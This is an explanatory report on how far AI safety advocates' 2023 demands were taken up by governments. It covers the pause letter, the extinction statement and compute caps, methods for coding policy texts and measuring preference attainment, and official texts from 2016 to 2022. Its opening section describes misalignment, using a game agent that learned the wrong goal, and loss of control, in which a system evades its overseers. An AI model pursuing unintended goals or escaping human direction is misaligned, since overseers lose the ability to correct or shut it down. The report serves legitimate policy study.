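# How far AI safety concerns have entered government policy

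## What AI safety advocates asked governments to do by 2023

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm and, in its most ambitious form, to keep people in charge of systems that may outperform them at most tasks. The concern is about as old as computing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It became a matter of public policy in 2023, when researchers, campaigners and several heads of AI companies took requests to governments, ranging from a one-sentence acknowledgement of the concern to a worldwide limit on computing power.

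Those concerns and proposals make up the safety agenda. An advocacy group is any organisation that tries to change public policy, whether by campaigning, lobbying, research or placing staff. Judging how much of the agenda governments took up, by the end of 2023 and since, requires a record of what the advocates wanted at the time, in terms precise enough to check.

### Basic terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. It can happen without malice or a programming error. In a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. The mistake was harmless in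 a game, but safety advocates fear the same kind of mistake in a system that can make plans, move money and write software.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the European Union later adopted nearly the same definition in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A misaligned system would cause this only if it could also evade its overseers and people had deployed it with enough access to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

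A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. A misaligned AI system might cause such harm, or a person might misuse a system that works as designed, for instance to make a biological weapon. An existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters when reading official texts, because a government can worry about people using AI to make weapons without accepting that people might lose control of the AI.

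A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined the term more narrowly for policy, as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation and suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a first approximation. A rule of that kind sets a compute threshold, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) above which it applies.

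### Recognition of the risk

The least demanding request was that governments acknowledge the danger. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

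The statement does not specify a law, agency or limit, which helps explain why people who disagreed about all of those could sign it. Part of it can still be checked, since an official text either mentions extinction as a risk from AI or does not. A government could meet that part with a line in a speech. "A global priority" is vaguer, and it would be hard to prove that any government had failed to treat the risk as one.

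In *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023), published the same day, the Future of Life Institute told governments to recognise the gravity of the moment. The think tank had made a much larger request two months earlier, and it complained that there had been "no hint of a pause".

### Restriction: a pause, then a cap

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. If the companies did not act quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". No government did so in 2023. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to ensure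 that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* put the total above 30,000.

A pause in this sense is temporary, unlike a ban, which has no end date. The letter did not say how to measure a system's power, so a minister who wanted to comply would first have had to decide what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

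In *Taking control*, written for the campaign group Control AI in October, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a ban on training AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, which they estimated was roughly the scale of ChatGPT. This limit was stricter than the one in the March letter, which would have allowed models at the level of GPT-4, and it would not expire after six months. The only exception would be the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which member governments would run as the world's sole project on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. Its staff would study how to control such systems in a closed, guarded facility. MAGIC could also adjust the cap as training techniques improved.

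Miotti and Wasil also proposed a second threshold below the cap, but gave no figure for it. To develop a system between the two, a company would need a regulator's approval, and the company would have to prove that its system kept the risk of extinction acceptably low. This amounts to a severe form of licensing, because they also admitted that experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in that sense. Until someone worked out how, the approval requirement would have worked much like an extension of the ban. Development below the lower threshold, which they took to be the great majority of all AI work, would continue as before.

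Advocates also wanted a "kill switch", a standing arrangement that would let officials halt a training run or withdraw a released model. They proposed that governments test it with drills, such as taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Before the summit, the advocates also set out what they would count as success. Voluntary measures that left companies to govern themselves would be insufficient. An adequate result would require everyone present to acknowledge the extinction risk and agree in principle to limit scaling, the building of ever larger and more autonomous systems. An excellent result would require world leaders to accept concrete limits and commit to ending the race to AGI.

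### Oversight, with and without a pause

Most of the detailed requests went further than asking governments to recognise the risks of AI but stopped short of asking them to restrict its development. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), published three weeks after the March letter, made seven recommendations that the institute meant to apply whether or not the laboratories stopped. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release, after checking, among other things, whether someone could turn them into weapons. Access to large amounts of computing power would require a completed risk assessment. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers, and chips would carry firmware that could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. National agencies would set the thresholds, demand impact assessments and enforce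 the results.

The rest of the paper dealt with liability, leaks, research funding and the labelling of AI-generated content. The institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be liable for harm even where nobody could prove negligence. It also asked for at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory to go to technical safety work, noting an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked on the subject full time. The institute accepted that governments might not manage all this in six months. It argued for the pause on the grounds that legislation is slow and the technology fast, so stopping the technology for a while would "hold the moving target still".

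Other advocates wanted oversight without a pause. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a way to enforce compliance, with licences as one option. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside experts to check. A particular model might go unreleased as a result, but development across the industry would continue. The group worried openly about both stifling innovation and moving too slowly to keep pace with AI.

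In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect the most advanced projects and require audits. They also raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, a mild restriction. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they wanted no regulation of this kind below a significant capability threshold. They differed from the March letter partly on timing. The letter had quoted an earlier OpenAI remark that developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of computation, and its signatories replied that the point had arrived.

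Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, took a position between the two. They wanted regulators to have access to advanced systems before deployment and to require model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems and to pause development "in response to worrying capabilities", though a government could give itself these powers without ever using them. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, the group moved closer to Miotti and Wasil on one point by asking that developers have to prove their plans were safe.

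Some advocates supported more than one of these positions. Bengio signed the March letter and the May statement, then led the October paper, which does not call for an immediate pause. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, signed the March letter and co-wrote both *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Managing AI Risks*, though the first carried a notice that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. Someone who thought a pause wise in March could still want registration and testing if no pause came.

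### Demands that belonged to others too

At the same time, a second group of advocates pressed governments about discrimination, privacy and labour, where AI was already causing harm in everyday life or might soon do so. Typical examples are a credit-scoring system that gives members of an ethnic group lower scores, or a false facial recognition match that leads to an innocent person's arrest. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argued that developers should be accountable for their models throughout the product's life, not only when someone deploys them.

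Safety advocates recognized that some measures could address both present and future harms, and they promoted those measures. Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* identifies legal liability, closer scrutiny of how companies build models, and human oversight of automated decisions as examples, and it quotes AI Now on the first two. Audits and transparency would also address both kinds of harm. Some of the proposals in AI Now Institute's *Appendix 3 Comparison of FDA Mechanisms and AI Regulatory Proposals* would combine safety testing and disparate-impact testing, which checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, in one risk assessment.

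People disagree about whether the two causes compete for attention. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors argued in 2023 that dealing with present and future harms was "not a question of either/or". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues the opposite, that policymakers have limited resources and should give most of their time to the more urgent harms. It relies on the premise that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That premise is now out of date, but the point about limited attention does not depend on it.

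Because of the overlap, a law that requires audits may have nothing to do with fear of misalignment. The required tests usually show whether it reflects the safety agenda. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or evade human control suggest that it does, while tests for bias alone do not. The checklist omits liability, although nearly every group wanted it, because a rule that makes developers pay for harm reads much the same whichever harm its drafters had in mind.

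### Ten demands to check

A concern or proposal counts as adopted if it appears in government policy, whatever the cause. Adoption ranges from a mention in a document to an outright ban. Of the ten demands, numbers 1 and 2 concern recognition, 3 to 7 concern oversight, and 8 to 10 concern restriction. Research funding fits imperfectly under recognition, but is placed there because it shows that a government takes the problem seriously without requiring companies to do anything.

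1. An official text states that AI could cause human extinction, or a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war.
2. The government sets aside public money for technical research on keeping AI systems aligned and under human control.
3. A national body has the expertise and the legal power to oversee companies that build frontier models.
4. The law requires developers to register models above a compute threshold with the government and to report serious safety incidents.
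5. The law requires people independent of the developer to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release.
6. A developer needs a government licence, for which it must present evidence of safety, to train or release a model above a stated threshold.
7. Governments have founded an international institution that can inspect frontier AI projects or that carries out the most dangerous research itself.
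8. Officials have the legal power to stop a training run or withdraw a released model when they judge the danger too great.
9. A government has imposed a pause of at least six months on training models above a stated level of capability.
10. A government has banned, with no end date, the training of models above a fixed amount of computation.

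## How to tell whether a proposal has been adopted

A law that makes AI companies register their largest models would mostly meet the fourth of the ten demands. Safety advocates might have persuaded the legislature to pass it, but the legislature might also have copied it from another country or wanted the register for trade policy. The text would look much the same in each case. Adoption is easier to establish than influence, because it depends only on whether the policy exists. Claiming influence means claiming that some part of the policy would not have come about without the advocates.

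Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence in the same causal way and points out that a group can have it without any visible gain. A group that fails to get the law it wants may still have prevented a worse one. A safety group might lose its own bill but help defeat another that would have banned any regulation of AI. A checklist of the group's demands would miss that influence. Influence can also be hard to see when lobbyists shape a proposal while officials are drafting it, because they then have little reason to attend the hearings.

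*Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) says that influence cannot be measured directly. Researchers infer it, either from how success varies with groups' resources and tactics or by working out what would have happened without the groups. Process tracing, interviews and searches for copied text can help with that. Judging whether a proposal has been adopted requires only the texts and a consistent way of reading them.

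### Measures from the study of protest and lobbying

The sociologist William Gamson faced the same difficulty in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. He scored each group on two outcomes. "Acceptance" meant that its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, by consulting or negotiating with it. "New advantages" meant that those people got what the group had sought for them. He did not require proof that the group had caused the gains, so his second measure is close to adoption as defined here.

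A group can gain acceptance without new advantages, which Gamson called co-optation, or new advantages without acceptance, which he called pre-emption. A government would be co-opting safety researchers if it put them on its advisory boards but changed no policy, and pre-empting them if it refused to meet them but required independent testing of frontier models. Only in the second case would it have adopted anything, although invitations and meetings matter to advocates and may lead to policy later.

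Paul Schumaker, a political scientist, published a finer division in the same year. He distinguished five ways in which officials can respond to a protest group. In the case of a demand that companies report serious AI incidents, they would work as follows:

- Access: officials agree to hear the group's case for reporting.
- Agenda: a legislature takes up a bill on the subject.
- Policy: the bill becomes law.
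- Output: an agency sets up the reporting system and enforces it.
- Impact: the harm that worried the group becomes less common.

At the last two stages, output and impact, a policy's effects can differ from its wording. A reporting law produces little output if there are no staff to read the reports. Impact is even harder to judge when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, because twenty years without one would be consistent with both a successful law and a danger that never existed. Research on lobbying usually stops at the policy stage for practical reasons. Bernhagen and colleagues, for example, define an outcome as the policy that results from a decision and exclude its effects on society.

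### Five levels of adoption

Schumaker's stages are too coarse for the demands AI safety advocates made. A duty to report incidents and a permanent ban on large training runs would both count as "policy", while a written promise that never became law would not clearly fit any stage. The adoption scale below adapts his stages to make these distinctions. It is a working tool for this subject only, and nobody has tested it as a research instrument.

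| Level | What counts | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official text or speech presents the concern or proposal as worth attention | A text that raises the concern only to dismiss it |
| Commitment | A government states what it will do about it | A general assurance that it takes the risk seriously |
| Institution | A public body or programme is at work on it, with staff or money | A body that exists only in an announcement |
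| Binding duty | A law or regulation in force obliges someone to act | A voluntary code, or a bill |
| Prohibition | A law or regulation in force forbids the activity, for a time or for good | A rule that permits the activity under conditions |

Some cases are close to the line between a binding duty and a prohibition. A licensing law forbids unlicensed work, but it counts as a binding duty because a company that meets the conditions may go ahead. A pause required by law counts as a prohibition while it lasts.

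The levels are in rough order of how much they constrain people, but the steps between them are not equal. A drafter can add a mention in one sentence, but a binding duty usually requires a legislative majority or an existing legal power, and then somebody has to enforce it. Numbering the levels from one to five and averaging them would therefore mislead. A country with two commitments and a country with one mention and one institution would both average two, though the scale doesn't show that they have adopted equally much. It is safer to report which levels a government has reached on each demand.

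A government does not have to go through the levels in order. It can open a research institute before it has promised anything, and a legislature can impose a duty by law without mentioning the concern behind it. The government can also repeal the duty later and keep the institute. Each level therefore needs its own entry, with a start date and, where relevant, an end date.

The level a proposal reaches does not show whether its advocates got what they wanted. Those who wanted governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction fully succeeded when an official text did so, even though acknowledgment is the lowest level. Those who wanted a cap on training did not get it even where governments created a binding duty to register models. The level can also be a poor guide to practical effect, since a well-funded institute may change more than a legal duty to file a one-page form.

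### Coding the texts

Deciding whether a document mentions misalignment takes judgement. Social scientists make such judgements repeatable through coding, in which readers sort pieces of text into categories by written rules. They first choose how much text to code at a time. If they code whole documents, a 90-page strategy with one sentence on loss of control counts the same as a strategy devoted to it. If they code single sentences, they lose context, because "such systems could escape oversight" makes little sense without the sentence before it. Coding by paragraph is a workable compromise for policy documents, if coders may also read the surrounding text.

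The rules go into a codebook. Its entry for misalignment would define the term and then cover the difficult cases. A passage about systems that "develop objectives of their own" counts even without the word "misalignment", but a ministry's plan to "align" its AI policy with its neighbours' does not. A warning that terrorists could use AI to design a virus belongs under misuse. Coders usually try a draft codebook on a few documents, argue about the results and rewrite the entries before starting on the main collection.

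Two people then code the same passages without consulting each other. Suppose that they read 100 passages and give the same answer on 90. That looks good until one sees where the agreement lies. In this example, each coder has marked ten passages as misalignment:

| | Second coder: misalignment | Second coder: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: misalignment | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First coder: other | 5 | 85 | 90 |
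| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders together marked 15 passages as misalignment, but they agreed on only five of those. Nearly all of their agreement was on passages unrelated to misalignment.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept to the same overall proportions but handed out the labels at random. Both would mark a passage as misalignment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So pₑ is 0.82, and

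κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The coders achieved 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance. If the topic had been common, with each coder marking 50 passages, pₑ would have been 0.5 and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Raw agreement looks better than it is when a topic is rare. A coder who marked nothing would still agree with a careful colleague on 90 of the 100 passages, but kappa would be zero.

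Statisticians have also criticised kappa, because it can be low merely when a category is rare. In 1990, Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative cases separately as a remedy. In the example, the coders made 20 positive marks between them and ten had a match, so agreement is 50% on positive cases and 94% on negative ones. Misalignment and loss of control are likely to be rare in most collections of government documents, so both percentages are worth reporting alongside kappa. Researchers can also test their coders on a sample with extra passages that probably concern the topic. This shows more clearly where the codebook fails, but the kappa from such a sample does not apply to the full collection.

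The five levels of adoption also complicate measuring agreement. Ordinary kappa penalizes a confusion between mention and commitment as much as one between mention and prohibition. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but somebody has to choose the weights, and there is no obvious choice because the steps between levels are uneven.

Coding can also check information from other sources. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) relied on interviews with officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to establish what each lobby group had wanted. To test the officials' accounts, two coders independently read the groups' written submissions and placed 251 positions on a three-point scale, and a third coder settled the few disagreements. The coders could not find the issue in twelve of the submissions. Agreement between the interviews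 and the documents was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that also suits ordered scales. Klaus Krippendorff recommends a level of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions.

Klüver (2009) compared lobby groups' texts with the final policy to see which groups had won, and found that hand-coding and two computer methods based on word frequencies gave highly correlated results. Language models can now do much of the coding, but their results also need to be checked against human coding. Coders who agree can still be wrong, because two people, or a person and a model, can share a mistaken idea of what misalignment is and apply it consistently.

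### Preference attainment

Coding establishes what a policy contains. To judge how much of a group's wishes it fulfils, researchers measure preference attainment: how close the outcome came to what the group wanted, compared with the starting point. They place three positions on a line. The group's ideal point is p, the status quo is q and the outcome is o. Attainment is then

A = (|p − q| − |p − o|)/|p − q|

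The vertical bars mean distance, regardless of direction. The numerator is how far the policy has moved towards the group's ideal, and the denominator is how far the group wanted it to move.

Suppose policy on testing frontier models before release is scored from 0, where nobody outside the company tests them, to 10, where independent experts test every one. The status quo is 0, a safety group wants 10, and a new law moves policy to 3. The group's distance from its goal falls from ten units to seven, so A = (10 − 7)/10 = 0.3. A second group that wanted exactly 3 scores (3 − 0)/3 = 1.0, even if it never wrote a letter or met an official. The safety group scores only 0.3 even if its years of campaigning caused the whole move from 0 to 3.

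Measures of success that ignore the status quo can be misleading. Dür and colleagues give the example of two groups with ideal points of 20 and 50 and an outcome of 35. Both are 15 units from the outcome, so a simple measure of closeness makes them equally successful. But if the policy would have been at 20 without a decision, the first group has lost 15 units and the second has gained 15. They call q the reversion point, the policy that applies if nobody agrees on anything new.

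They used a version of the measure without the division, |p − q| − |p − o|, which records how many units a group gained or lost. The two groups in the testing example both score 3 on this version. The choice of version can change a study's findings. Bernhagen and colleagues calculated relative improvement both as a difference and as a fraction for the same European data, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54. The fraction measures how much of its programme a group obtained, while the difference measures how far policy moved in the group's direction.

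The fraction also doesn't work for groups that want no change. If p equals q, the denominator is zero and A is undefined. This is common. In the European data, 36% of business actors wanted exactly the reversion point, and an AI company that opposed all new regulation would be in the same position. The difference version still works in this case, and would count any new rule as a loss for the company.

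Dür and colleagues applied the measure to 70 legislative proposals, from which they drew 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions taken by lobby groups and other non-state actors. One issue was the noise of car tyres. Manufacturers wanted no tightening of the limits, a position scored at 0, the same as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger car tyres, which was scored at 100. The final rule set limits of 70 to 74 decibels depending on the tyre's width, and an official placed it at 75. The environmental groups therefore gained 75 points, and the manufacturers lost 75.

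Across the sample, citizen groups won on 65% of their positions and business actors on 39%. Business was still typically closer to the final outcome than citizen groups, because it had started close to the status quo and lost some ground, while they had started far away and gained a good deal. Someone who looked only at the final laws could easily have concluded that business had got its way.

Even so, Dür and colleagues call these scores success rather than influence, because a group can get what it wants by luck. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) surveyed interest group leaders in eight European polities. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they hardly lobbied. The survey recorded leaders' perceptions and took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, but its results make it hard to treat a high score as evidence of effective lobbying.

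A group's ideal point, the policy it most wants, needs to be identified as carefully as the outcome. Dür notes that groups often state a bargaining position without revealing their real preference. A campaign might ask for a ban in the hope of getting licensing. Before the British summit, Miotti and Wasil described both an adequate result and an excellent one, and a modest agreement would have scored much higher against the first than the second. Publishing both scores is better than choosing one standard without saying so.

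The formula subtracts positions, so it also needs a scale on which equal distances mean equal amounts. The five levels of adoption are not such a scale, so entering "mention = 1" and "prohibition = 5" would produce a number with no clear meaning. The formula works better for demands with natural units, such as the Future of Life Institute's 25% share for safety work in any new national AI laboratory. If the share rose from zero to 10%, A would be 0.4.

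Even with natural units, the analyst has to choose a scale. Suppose that a registration rule applies above 10²⁷ FLOP, advocates want it to apply above 10²⁴, and the government lowers the threshold to 10²⁶. Measured in operations, the government has moved 90% of the way to the advocates' position. Measured in powers of ten, which is how engineers usually compare training runs, it has moved a third of the way. To guard against false precision, Dür and colleagues repeated their analysis with only three results, in which a group won, lost or stayed within five points of where it had started. For AI policy, these cruder categories are often a more honest way to report the outcome than a percentage.

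Preference attainment has nonetheless become the standard approach. Vannoni (2016), in *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models*, complained that it had come to dominate the study of interest groups before anyone had properly discussed its strengths and limits. Dür sees its main advantage as the ability to detect the results of secret lobbying. He expects it to overstate influence and process tracing to understate it, and he recommends using more than one method on the same case. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, likewise used several measures in a study of 312 Swiss energy policy stakeholders, comparing preference attainment with the groups' own view of their influence and with their reputation among others.

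### Common errors and their remedies

A researcher who reads only famous documents will find a lot of adoption, because documents such as summit declarations on AI safety will naturally mention it. The hundreds of lesser-known texts in which ministries discuss AI at length without mentioning loss of control are also evidence. Dür similarly criticizes case studies of lobbying for tending to cover the most contested decisions.

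His answer is to sample from a full list of decisions. Official registers omit proposals that lobbyists stopped before publication, so he suggests also asking lobbyists what they worked on most recently. Dür and colleagues drew their proposals at random but kept only those with some press coverage, then added six chosen without that filter to correct for the bias. A study of AI policy could do the equivalent by choosing its documents in advance, such as every national strategy published between two dates, and reporting how many contain nothing relevant.

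Counting bills as laws also overstates how much has been adopted. Legislators introduce far more bills than they pass, and a bill that passes can still be vetoed. California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the next month. A bill from a single member is not yet government policy, and one from the government is at most a commitment. Recording each measure's stage and the date, then checking it again later, avoids this error. Of the 112 issues that Bernhagen and colleagues studied, eight were unfinished. Officials confirmed that the Commission would withdraw the proposals behind three of them, so the researchers recorded the status quo as the outcome for those three and no outcome for the other five.

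Vague words are harder to deal with because drafters often choose them deliberately, partly so that people who disagree can all accept them. A government that promises "safe" AI may mean a self-driving car that stops for pedestrians, a chatbot that does not harm children, a system that resists hackers or a model that stays under human control. A codebook can require a passage to name a hazard or describe how the harm would occur before it counts towards the safety agenda, and can put "safe" on its own in a category for unspecified safety. Reporting the totals with and without that category gives a range. If 12 documents in 100 describe loss of control and another 40 only promise safe AI, the number that may have adopted the agenda is between 12 and 52, and most likely near 12.

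When several groups make the same demand, it is no harder to tell whether a government has adopted it, but it is very hard to tell how much influence each group had. If a government requires outside audits of AI models, the safety groups and the anti-discrimination groups that asked for them all get the same attainment score. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities* attributes much of the difficulty of this kind of research to movements, interest groups, parties, the press and public opinion all exerting pressure at the same time. Egerod and Junk estimated how far one lobby's success also depends on the activity of its opponents, so a group may do well in a given year partly because its opponents were busy elsewhere.

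A policy may also have been adopted for reasons other than public or advocacy pressure. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024) reviews articles from 68 journals over two decades and finds that, most often, neither public opinion nor advocacy influenced policy. Statistical studies try to separate the possible causes by controlling for them. Dür and colleagues, for instance, controlled for the number of groups on each side of an issue and the amount of press attention it received.

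Such controls are of little use with only a handful of AI laws to compare, so the details of a demand are more informative. An unusual threshold or phrase in a government's policy has few possible sources, especially if one group published it first.

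## Official texts from 2016 to 2022

Governments had been writing about superhuman AI for years before the campaigns of 2023. Some passages are surprisingly blunt, though hardly any had a noticeable effect on AI companies. These texts provide a baseline for judging the campaigns' influence, because campaigners can't take credit for ideas that officials had already published.

### The White House report of 2016

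In October 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science across the federal government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI policy. The council described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far more intelligent than people. In the dystopian version, it wrote, humans would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

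The council then concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought general AI, its term for AGI, was at least decades away, although a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. The council also argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. Either way, the government should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and invest in research on longer-term ones.

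That argument only works if general AI is far off. If it is 30 years away, research and good security practice may be about all a government can usefully do. If it is five years away, it calls for different policies than today's problems do, since nobody would cap training runs to protect privacy.

The report barely counts as a mention on the adoption scale. A coder could fairly object that the council raised the concern in order to dismiss it, but the council also wrote that "prudence dictates some attention" to harmful superintelligence, and it wanted research.

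A companion document, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, was more specific about the research. Its passage on long-term safety and "value-alignment" called for work on systems that rewrite their own software, including ways to confine them during evaluation and to check that they still pursued their designers' goals. This is recognisably the safety agenda of seven years later. The plan set priorities but gave no agency money to pursue them.

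AI safety groups followed the process. The White House had asked for public comments that June and received 161. Eight days after the report came out, MIRI, a Californian institute that works on alignment, quoted the council's assessment of superintelligence in a post titled *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

The European Parliament drafted a stronger statement but then removed it. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, who was in charge of drafting a resolution on robots and civil law, presented her first version, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). One of its introductory clauses warned that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades" and that, without preparation, this might threaten humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps "to ensure the survival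 of the species".

*Amendment 1* (2016) lists 132 amendments from members of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, five of which would have changed the clause. Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg wanted to delete it. Axel Voss wanted to keep the prediction about intellect and cut everything after it. Two other amendments would have softened the wording. Delvaux herself proposed replacing the "few decades" with "a long-term perspective" but keeping the warning about survival.

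The committee combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's vaguer date. The clause in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) states only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The full Parliament kept that wording in February 2017, when it passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The remaining text is a forecast about capability that mentions no hazard, so it would not count under a codebook that requires one.

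The committee did, however, add a sentence on control. The European Parliament's final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), calls it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times" but does not explain what might cause people to lose it. The sentence comes between a remark that robots should complement people and a warning about children and elderly people becoming attached to them, so it may have as much to do with dignity as with safety. It is weak evidence of concern about misalignment.

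Several of the resolution's proposals resemble proposals made in 2023. Members asked for a register of advanced robots, a European agency for robotics and AI, and research into possible long-term risks. An annex contained a voluntary code of conduct for engineers and a model licence under which designers should build in "kill switches". But the members' definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded a language model running in a data centre.

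These were also requests rather than commitments, because only the European Commission can propose most EU laws. The Commission had not created the agency by the end of 2022, but its draft AI Act of April 2021 required that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems, for example with a stop button. The Act was still a bill, and its list of high-risk uses covered areas such as hiring and credit scoring.

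### General principles, and two meanings of control

In May 2019, 42 countries endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. Under the principles, which are not legally binding, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their lives and pose no unreasonable safety risk. This applies to delivery robots as much as to frontier models. The principles don't mention misalignment or loss of control, so they count as unspecified safety. The OECD evidently saw this as a gap, and when it revised the principles in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways.

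In September 2021, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms for AI. One of the six basic norms is that AI be "controllable and trustworthy". The committee explained that people have the right to decline an AI service, and to stop interacting with an AI system or suspend its operation at any time. It also said that AI must always remain under human control.

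That last requirement is close to the opposite of what safety advocates call loss of control, although most of the norm concerns a consumer's freedom to say no. Elsewhere in Chinese technology policy, "secure and controllable" often means that China does not depend on foreign suppliers, so a keyword search for "controllable" would return many passages about chips and operating systems. The same committee's 2019 governance principles contain a line closer to the safety agenda, which called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI.

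Both Chinese documents were non-binding guidance, so the ethical norms count only as a mention of AI safety concerns. China had a binding rule on algorithms by March 2022, which required some recommendation services to register with the internet regulator, but it was aimed at influence over public opinion.

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and was mainly about staying ahead of China. The commissioners treated safety largely as a matter of reliability, asking how a commander could have "justified confidence" in an AI system. They rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons but recommended that the United States publicly affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

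Government policy later matched the commission's advice. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. This commitment to human control covers only one use of AI. It is also weak evidence of the commission's influence, because the commission had asked the government to affirm what it already did.

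### The UK's National AI Strategy

The British government acknowledged misalignment most directly. Its *National AI Strategy*, presented to Parliament in September 2021, was a ten-year plan to make the country an "AI superpower". Most of it is about skills, data, investment and exports. Near the end, in a chapter on governance, the government wrote that it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" such a system would mean for the UK and the world.

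The word "non-aligned" shows that this concern is about misalignment. The government listed misuse separately, with deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure as examples. It also distinguished "bad actors using AI" from the risks of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

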